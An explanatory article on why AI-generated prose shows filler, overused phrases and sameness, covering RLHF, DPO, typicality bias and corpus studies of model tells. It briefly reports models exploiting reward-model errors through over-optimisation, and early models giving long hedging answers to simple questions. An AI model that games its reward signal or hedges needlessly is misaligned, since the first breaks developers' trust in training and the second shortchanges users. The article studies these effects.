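# Sameness and filler in AI-written text, and why preference tuning may not remove them

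## What people object to in AI prose, and how a model gets its style

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write in a style that many readers recognise within a few lines. They use certain words, sentence structures and names far more often than human writers do, and their long passages often contain little information. Developers tune these models on human judgements of which answer is better, but this has not removed the prose that people dislike, and researchers disagree about why.

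The following paragraph, invented for illustration, has many of the usual faults:

> In today's fast-paced world, a community garden is more than just a plot of land. It's a vibrant tapestry of connection, growth, and resilience. It's not about the vegetables; it's about the people. Whether you're a seasoned gardener or a curious beginner, there's something for everyone.

These 46 words make roughly one claim, that people enjoy gardening together. The opening phrase would fit any subject, and the last sentence could describe any pastime. "More than just" and "it's not about" each introduce a plain description that nobody had insisted on, only to replace it with a grander one. "Vibrant tapestry" is a stock metaphor, and the abstract nouns after it are general enough to describe a bank.

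A reader who objects to AI prose may have any of three complaints. One is filler, meaning text that could be cut without losing information, which a reader can spot in a single document. Another is the density of tells, which are words, phrases and constructions that a model uses much more often than human writers do. Identifying tells requires comparing a body of AI text with a body of human text, because people wrote "it's not X, it's Y" long before chatbots existed. The third is sameness across texts, which a reader can see only by comparing several of them. If someone asks a model for ten paragraphs about gardens, all ten may use the word "tapestry", and a rival company's model may use it too.

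Fixing one of these faults can leave the others. "The garden isn't a hobby. It's a food supply: forty plots, two tonnes of vegetables a year" is concise and informative but still formulaic. The minutes of a human committee can contain pages of filler without a single AI tell. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one, which is a fault only when a reader compares them. A blogger at Putanumonit (2026) asked Claude to avoid the AI tells on Wikipedia's list and thought it did a decent job, "but it still doesn't have anything it wants to tell you".

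People often use the word "slop" for all of these complaints. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy defined the term. Nine of them mentioned irrelevance, seven repetition and five low information density. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by models. The editors often highlighted the same passages, but their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance. Problems with relevance, information density and tone best predicted whether an editor judged a text to be slop. Three editors are a small sample, but their markings suggest that empty writing bothers readers at least as much as repeated phrasing.

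### From next-word prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

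A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The result is called a base model. It has no single style, since it will continue a legal brief as a legal brief and a forum quarrel as a forum quarrel. It also makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as a page of exam questions would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with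 human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.

Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they trained InstructGPT, a method OpenAI reused with small changes for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors wrote. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), already gives the model a style, because the model learns the wording of the examples along with their helpfulness.

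Preference tuning came next. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking gave a set of pairwise comparisons (six for four answers, 36 for nine). The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

Turning verdicts into numbers requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

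P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula allows for disagreement between raters, and the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They also judged whole answers, so a preference for the better-reasoned answer also counted in favor of any stale metaphor it contained.

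In the last step the assistant writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without a brake, the assistant would drift towards whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model scores wrongly. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

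maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the SFT model it started from. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to answer y after prompt x. KL is zero if nothing has changed. For an answer that has become ten times as likely, the log is about 2.3. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

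*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by preventing the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. But the penalty ties the model to π₀, which has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the model incurs no penalty for keeping a mannerism it learned from the example answers.

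Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward and any β, there is a formula for the model that maximises the objective. They rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The resulting formula for the raters' choices contains only β and the probabilities of π and π₀, so developers can fit π directly to the recorded choices. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more force where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard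 method on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Because the two methods share an objective and a source of data, a flaw in the objective or the data is likely to affect both methods.

### When the complaint arose

People have objected to the style for as long as tuned models have existed. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's mistakes. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model is "often excessively verbose and overuses certain phrases". The company blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and over-optimisation, in which training pushes so hard for a high reward that the model exploits the reward model's errors.

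Sameness across answers also drew attention in 2022, when Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its tuned relative text-davinci-002. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs narrow to a few likely answers when many would be acceptable. Asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on individual tokens, while the base model's replies varied. Asked for a random number up to 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. The researcher who made the comparison, writing as janus, first attributed these results to RLHF, but later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources,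 text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, so some other form of post-training had produced the effect.

In 2023 and 2024, people complained about individual words in AI prose, especially "delve", and then adopted a general term, "slop". According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish of any kind. Scientific American dates references to "AI slop" to at least 2022. In *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) quotes a January 2024 example from Rolling Stone and a widely noticed tweet from that May comparing slop to spam. Two days after the tweet, Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, adopted the word for material that someone generates mindlessly and thrusts on people who didn't ask for it. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its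 word of the year for 2025, and the American Dialect Society did the same in January 2026 (Zimmer, 2026, *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*).

The word "slop" has never had a settled meaning. Merriam-Webster's definition covers videos and advertising images as well as prose. *Antislop*, a paper on removing overused phrases from models, applies the word only to repetitive wording, whereas the essay *On slop* criticises the word for conflating bad thinking with a recognisable AI register. People arguing about whether a model has "less slop" can therefore be talking about different things, if one side is counting phrases and the other is looking for content.

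### Why the prose survives

Preference tuning worked very well by its own measure. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Yet complaints about AI prose have continued into 2026. The programmer Sean Goedecke, who describes physically cringing at ChatGPT's punchy contrasts, is puzzled that OpenAI has been so slow to drop them. Why do models trained on people's preferences still write prose that people complain about?

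Part of the reason may be that the readers who complain have different tastes from the raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Even if raters and readers want the same thing, four explanations remain, and more than one may be true. Raters may have a typicality bias, favouring familiar wording when two answers are otherwise equally good, so that answers with stock phrases are preferred. Reward models may exaggerate weak or mistaken cues, for instance by treating length as a sign of quality well beyond the point where raters would. The training objective may be responsible, because it scores each answer alone and makes preferred answers more likely, without penalising the model for using the same good opening a hundred times. Or the models may learn the sameness from the examples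 they imitate, some of which other models wrote.

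## The recurring patterns and how they are measured

Readers' impressions of how models write are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes far less often than human writers do, yet many people still take an em dash as proof that a chatbot wrote the text. Wikipedia's editors keep a useful list of signs of AI writing, drawn from experience, but measuring how much more often models use a phrase than people do requires counting. An explanation of AI prose has to fit those counts, including how they change from one model to the next.

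### Comparing rates

The basic measure is the rate of a pattern in model text divided by its rate in human text:

ratio = (uses in model text / words of model text) / (uses in human text / words of human text)

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted the phrase "one of the most" in two collections of about eight million words each. It occurred 2,787 times in the model-written collection and 870 times in the human-written one, a ratio of about 3.2.

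Differences in subject matter can distort a ratio. Massaro also compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir generated by ChatGPT, with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*. The phrase "as an AI" appears 110 times in the ChatGPT memoir, but Adams, who died in 1918, had no reason to use it. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the models write on the same topics as the human authors.

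The date of the human text used for comparison also matters, because people may be picking up the models' vocabulary. If they are, a comparison with recent human writing would understate how unusual the models' writing is. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research suggesting that, since ChatGPT's release, people have more often used words that are typical of its output. Tommie Juzek of Florida State University, who supervised a similar project on podcasts, cautioned that ordinary language change could also explain the rise. Using human text from before ChatGPT avoids this problem, but a word that has since become common for unrelated reasons can then be mistaken for a sign of AI writing.

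High ratios are easy to misread. Suppose human writers use a phrase once in ten million words, and a model uses it 100 times as often. A reader would still meet it only once in 100,000 words of model text, about the length of a novel. The ratio would also be unstable, since two more human uses in those ten million words would cut it to a third. Any two collections of human writing also differ on many phrases, so a count of tells means more alongside the same count for two collections of human text.

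### A catalogue of tells

*AI Tells* (Druck et al., 2026) compares 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles that nine models each wrote on all the same topics. It defines a tell as any reasonably common word, short phrase or "frame" (a phrase with gaps of up to three words) that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers. Druck and colleagues found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models. They work for Graphite, a digital marketing agency that sells search optimisation, but they have released their articles and counts for others to check. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that all the models received one fixed prompt, which did not ask them to imitate people or avoid known tells. The counts therefore describe the models' default style for web articles, which a different prompt might change.

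Graphite's October update to *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 and compared ten models on 9,974 topics. These examples come from the two rounds:

| Kind of pattern | Example | Model | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word of vague praise | "dependable" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 |
| Stock transition | "adds another layer" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 |
| Contrast | "is more than a … it" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 |
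| Contrast | "less like a … and more like" | Claude Opus 5 | 105 |
| Correction | "rather than", "not just" and similar | GPT-6 Astra | 12 |
| Intensifier | "absolutely", "highly" and similar | Gemini | 13 |
| Announcement of importance | "this matters" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 116 |
| Look to the future | "looking ahead the" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 |

For The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), journalists compared the magazine's articles with versions that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok wrote without searching the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences. The journalists also compared the AI texts with three other news outlets and a set of novels, to avoid mistaking the magazine's house style for human writing in general. However, the models worked from AI-generated summaries of the articles, so some of the vocabulary may have come from the prompts.

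Single words become outdated fastest as signs of AI writing. Johndrow reports in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that versions of ChatGPT used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" about 150 times as often as people writing in the same genres, while versions of Meta's Llama used "unease" 60 to 100 times as often. These figures come from a 2024 study of older models. By July 2026, The Economist found that chatbots no longer used "delve" and used "tapestry" less often. They overused longer and more general words, such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences".

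Stock phrases accumulate over a long text. In the ChatGPT memoir of about 31,000 words, Massaro found "despite these challenges" 16 times and "I began to" more than 50 times. Massaro also divided the number of different four-word sequences in each text by the total number. The result was 0.99 for Henry Adams, who almost never repeated four words in the same order, and 0.76 for the memoir. In the eight-million-word collections, it was 0.89 for people and 0.69 for models. Massaro infers that the models also express fewer ideas, on the rough assumption that different wording means different content. That assumption is doubtful, because a writer can say the same thing in many ways.

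The best-known construction rejects one description in favour of another, as in "not X but Y". The Economist found that ChatGPT and Claude used such contrasts, along with "not only … but also" and groups of three, more often than human writers or the other two chatbots tested. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents in a year, but the phrase is not proof that a model wrote any one of them. The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) opened *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* with several lines in this style, then revealed that she had written them herself as an imitation.

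Punctuation has changed more than any other habit. In Graphite's articles, Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per thousand words, close to the human rate, while Opus 5.5 used 0.015. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 88% below the human rate. The Economist also found that ChatGPT used far fewer em dashes than human writers, but it found that Claude used more. That difference could come from its choice of human writers or from the version of Claude. It reported that the chatbots used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any parentheses. They also wrote longer sentences and overused "and" more than any other word. Some of the punctuation was missing because the models did not quote experts.

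Models also overuse stock phrases to start sentences and end articles. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tested 13 models and found that every one overused "However" at the start of a sentence, on average at more than four times the human rate. At the end of an article, "looking ahead" and "what comes next" introduce a forecast or summary that would often fit a different article just as well.

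Other tells make a claim sound weighty without adding to it. Opus 5.5 uses "meaningful" eight times as often as people do, though the word rates something without describing it. Similarly, "this matters" is often used without giving a reason. In fiction, the content also repeats, and the same character names and lighthouses appear in story after story.

### Old tells fade and new ones appear

Druck and colleagues tracked 11 well-known signs of AI writing, including "delve" and "landscape", across successive models from each company. Their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the company. Astra uses them 29% less often than human writers. Checking only for these words would make it seem that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

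The full counts are less encouraging. Astra has around 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in either model occur in both. The phrase "in addition" is 14 times as common in Sol's articles as in Astra's, and "need not" is 17 times as common in Astra's as in Sol's. Claude has improved more steadily, from 3,746 tells in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. But its habits have also changed. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does, and Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did.

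Which model seems most human depends on the measure. Graphite also compared how often each word appears, using a divergence score that is zero when two collections use every word equally often. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 against the human articles, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, while Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for Sol. Astra was closer than either Claude model to the human articles on "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human articles averaged 6.65, Astra 7.91, Opus 5.5 10.57 and Opus 5 16.75. Claude Opus 5 assigned these scores, so they depend on one model's judgement of style. Only Claude's divergence scores support The Economist's conclusion that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update.

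Druck told Franzen that he suspected developers were testing for particular tells and trying to remove them. That would explain why famous tells have declined much faster than the total. Suppressing the old tells might have produced the new ones (displacement), or the new ones might come from unrelated changes in training. Comparing finished models cannot show which explanation is right, because companies change many things between versions.

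Models from different companies also write differently. Druck and colleagues found that 65% of tells were unique to one model family. For example, Astra favours corrections such as "not simply", Claude Opus 5 superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro formal transitions such as "furthermore". The threshold exaggerates the separation somewhat, since a phrase that one family uses at 2.1 times the human rate and another at 1.9 times counts as unique to the first. Other evidence still points to distinct house styles. Scientific American describes a comparison in which Gemini wrote "high blood sugar" 158 times and ChatGPT 25 times, because ChatGPT preferred "glucose". *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could identify almost perfectly which of the three biggest labs had produced a text. A shared cause, such as human raters' taste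 for familiar wording, would therefore have to be compatible with each company's models favouring different phrases.

### Grammar, and what post-training changes

Vocabulary changes with each model release, but some grammatical habits have lasted longer. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models extracts of human writing from genres including academic articles and TV scripts. Each model received 500 words and had to write the next 500, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). The researchers then measured 66 linguistic features, using a system that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing genres. They compared each model's text with the human author's own continuation, which had the same topic and genre.

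The tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people. One sentence from GPT-4o contains two: "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "expansion" from "expand". GPT-4o used the agentless passive, as in "the window was broken", half as often as people. A classifier given only the linguistic features identified the right source out of seven (one human and six models) 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing among equally common sources.

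Reinhart and colleagues found that the Llama base models imitated the human text better than their tuned versions did. The base models had already been trained on web text, including its clichés, so this result suggests that much of the dense, noun-heavy style comes from post-training. The tuned models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the result does not show which stage is responsible.

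Later tests found the same habits in other models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with people in several genres, from conversation to academic prose. The models used participial clauses and nominalisations more often than people did almost everywhere; the exception was Qwen's creative writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. The paper connects the drop in pronouns with the loss of arguments from personal experience.

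Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tried to account for the natural variation within human writing. They split British texts in two, gave the first 500 words to a model and compared its continuation with the author's. Instead of treating features separately, they combined them into Biber's six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how far it sounds like conversation rather than a report. For each dimension they calculated:

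score = average difference between the model's continuation and the author's / standard error of the difference between the author's two halves

The denominator accounts for the way authors change style within a text too. Most models moved towards reporting information and away from conversation. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts most closely, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well. Every model did much worse in Czech, where the best had an overall score near 40. Even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher than that.

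Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on these dimensions. The less likely tokens that a higher temperature lets through can still belong to the same style. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) had a large effect. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a one-line instruction. Some of the gap between base and tuned models may also come from prompting, because the base models simply continued the text, while the tuned models needed an instruction to continue it for at least 5,000 words.

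Two further results suggest that post-training doesn't cause every tell. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found that both base and tuned models differed from human text on most of 24 features, with an average of 19.9 across the 13 models. However, it counted every difference above 10% equally, no matter how large. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model write essays on ten topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned one used none in 9,241. These counts are small, but the result indicates that post-training doesn't always increase em dash use. The habit in other models may depend on how each company trained them.

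### Judging filler

Counting phrases detects filler only when it uses stock wording. Someone has to read the text to find sentences that are original but empty. Shaib and colleagues turned their experts' definitions of slop into a list of faults under three headings. Information utility covers density (the amount of content for a text's length) and relevance. Information quality covers factual errors and bias. Style quality covers structure (repetition and templates), coherence, and tone (including verbosity and needlessly complex words).

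Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one of the three copy-editors highlighted overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. For their verdicts on whole texts, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is much more common than the other, and the editors called only about 36% of articles slop. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to handle that imbalance, was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21.

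By AC1, the editors agreed more on particular faults, with 0.75 for factual errors and 0.55 for density, but only 0.15 for structure. Their kappa for factual errors and density was still below 0.2. The faults associated with a verdict of slop also depended on the type of text. In news articles they were poor coherence, tone, density and relevance, while in short answers to search queries the strongest signs were factual errors and bad structure. A developer who asked raters to mark down slop would therefore get a noisy signal, and would probably do better to ask about specific faults.

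So far, software is a poor substitute for the editors. The best statistical model that Shaib and colleagues built would correctly pick which of two texts an editor had called slop about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also asked GPT-5 to judge the texts using the editors' guide. It called 8% of them slop, compared with 34% for the editors, and its agreement with the editors was no better than chance.

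### Repetition across answers

When researchers compare many answers to one request, exact matching would miss paraphrases. A common solution is to use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

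similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, at a temperature of 1. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Qwen gave an identical motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

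How extreme these similarity scores look depends heavily on the baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, which makes 0.8 look extreme. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone. They looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, but a much smaller excess than the first baseline implied. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated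 pairs only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues' re-examination also found that models often compare time to a river. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. Weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the original models' answers. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but dropped it because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

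Studies of rewriting avoid this difficulty because the human originals are available for comparison. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had models polish and rewrite people's texts. The content mostly survived, but the texts became more alike in style, and the variance in their writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the texts.

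Jiang and colleagues also studied how people judge different answers to an open-ended request. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 verdicts on each of 500 pairs. Raters often split over which answer was better. They then compared the average human ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched less closely for answers that raters disagreed about, and for answers that they rated about equally. Part of this drop is statistical, since correlations shrink when the human scores lie close together. But if people as a group like two answers equally and a reward model scores one higher, training on its scores will favour that answer.

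## First explanation: the people who rate answers prefer familiar wording

According to this explanation, preference tuning works as designed. It makes models write what raters like, which includes familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference for the familiar "typicality bias". In *Verbalized Sampling*, they argue that it would narrow a model's answers even if the training algorithm had no faults and the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly, because an accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' bias.

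Zhang and colleagues start with psychological research. People tend to like things more after meeting them often (the mere-exposure effect, studied since the 1960s). They also tend to judge text that is easy to take in as truer and better than text that takes effort, an effect of processing fluency. Other research they cite suggests that people judge easily recalled ideas to be more likely and look less critically at information that fits what they already believe. A rater choosing between two equally good story openings may therefore prefer the one that resembles more of the stories they have read. This research predates chatbots, so it makes the behaviour plausible but doesn't show that people rating chatbot answers behave this way.

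### How a small bias could narrow the answers

To turn the idea into a formula, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of how typical a text is. They used the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives it, because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles much of what people have written. They then split the reward for answer y to prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

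Here q is the answer's true quality, π₀ is the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (The original formula has a third term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) The reward depends only on quality if α is zero, but if α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues treat the base model as the starting point of preference tuning. The model that best balances reward against the KL penalty is then:

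π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the right-hand side gives each answer a weight, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Substituting the two-part reward produces the factor exp((α/β) log π₀), which equals π₀ raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π₀ already in the formula gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(q(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

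Among equally good answers, the quality factor cancels, so the tuned model samples each one in proportion to its base probability raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of the most likely answers. Lowering the temperature to 1/γ would have a similar effect, except that temperature acts on one token at a time and γ acts on whole answers.

Suppose a base model would begin a story in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The table shows the result for α = 0.57, an estimate from real ratings, and two illustrative values of β:

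| Opening | Base model | Tuned, β = 1 (γ = 1.57) | Tuned, β = 0.1 (γ = 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 14% | 0.2% |

With the weaker penalty, the model almost always uses opening A, although nobody thinks it is better than B or C.

A modest difference in quality can outweigh the bias. With β = 0.1, opening B would become as likely as A if its quality were 0.34 points higher. In the Bradley-Terry model, raters with no typicality bias would prefer B with that lead about 58% of the time. Typicality bias therefore matters mainly when answers are close in quality. It should have the most effect on requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories, and little effect on an arithmetic problem with one correct answer.

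In practice, preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model, so the formula multiplies that model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. The range of answers still narrows, but which answers the model favours also depends on habits it learned from the example answers used in SFT.

### Whether raters reward typical answers

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers that people had scored for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, which gave 6,874 pairs. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

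Raters tended to prefer the more typical answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. By these estimates, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a 59% or 60% chance of being preferred. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

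This is good evidence that typical answers tend to win, but some of the effect may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation and completeness, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and easier for a base model to predict. Length could also contribute, since raters often favour longer answers, and later tokens tend to be easier to predict because more text comes before them. The estimate of α may therefore partly reflect real quality, which developers would want the model to learn.

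Zhang and colleagues also tested how often a base model gave the higher probability to the answer that raters had preferred. Across five base models and four datasets, this happened about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lowest figure is within sampling error of chance. The test did not control for answer quality. In one dataset, GPT-4 had judged the answers instead of people, and its judgements seem to favour typical text too, so this preference may not depend on human psychology.

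A mismatch in the measure of typicality causes more trouble for the theory. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. The HelpSteer test used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, then for answers of n tokens:

γ = 1 + α / (βn)

For three openings of 20 tokens each, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is about 1.3 instead of 6.7. The tuned model would use the openings 55%, 28% and 17% of the time, close to the base model's 50%, 30% and 20%. The HelpSteer result is evidence that raters prefer typical text, but it cannot show that this preference is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

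The two measures also have opposite implications for filler. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and someone adds a predictable ten-token stock phrase that averages −0.5. The answer's average rises from −2 to −1.5, but its total falls from −40 to −45. With α = 0.57, raters who respond to the average would prefer the padded version about 57% of the time, other things being equal, while raters who respond to the total would prefer the original. A bias towards a high average could therefore help to explain filler, but it would cause little collapse in long answers. A bias towards a high total could cause severe collapse, but it would also push models towards short answers, and tuned models are better known for long ones.

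### Whether raters like the overused words

Typicality bias explains sameness more easily than it explains tells. Sharpening can make a common choice nearly universal, but a choice that already has a 30% chance can become at most 3.3 times as common. Words such as "delve" are rare in human writing, so a preference for typical wording would not obviously favour them. Raters might still like them for another reason, perhaps because they sound educated.

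Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated this in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first looked for words that become more common after post-training. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 medical paper abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned ("Instruct") versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, and had both continue the text. Each version produced more than two million words.

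The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. The rates for "nuanced" were 51.4 and 0.6. The base model's rate for "nuanced" rests on only one or two uses, so the 84-fold increase is imprecise, but the 29-fold increase for "underscore" is better supported. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors had in the second halves of their abstracts. The list included 28 of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI writing.

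These results connect the overused words to post-training, but the tuned Llama model had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the more plausible source, though their comparison cannot rule out that the model picked up the words by imitating example answers during supervised fine-tuning.

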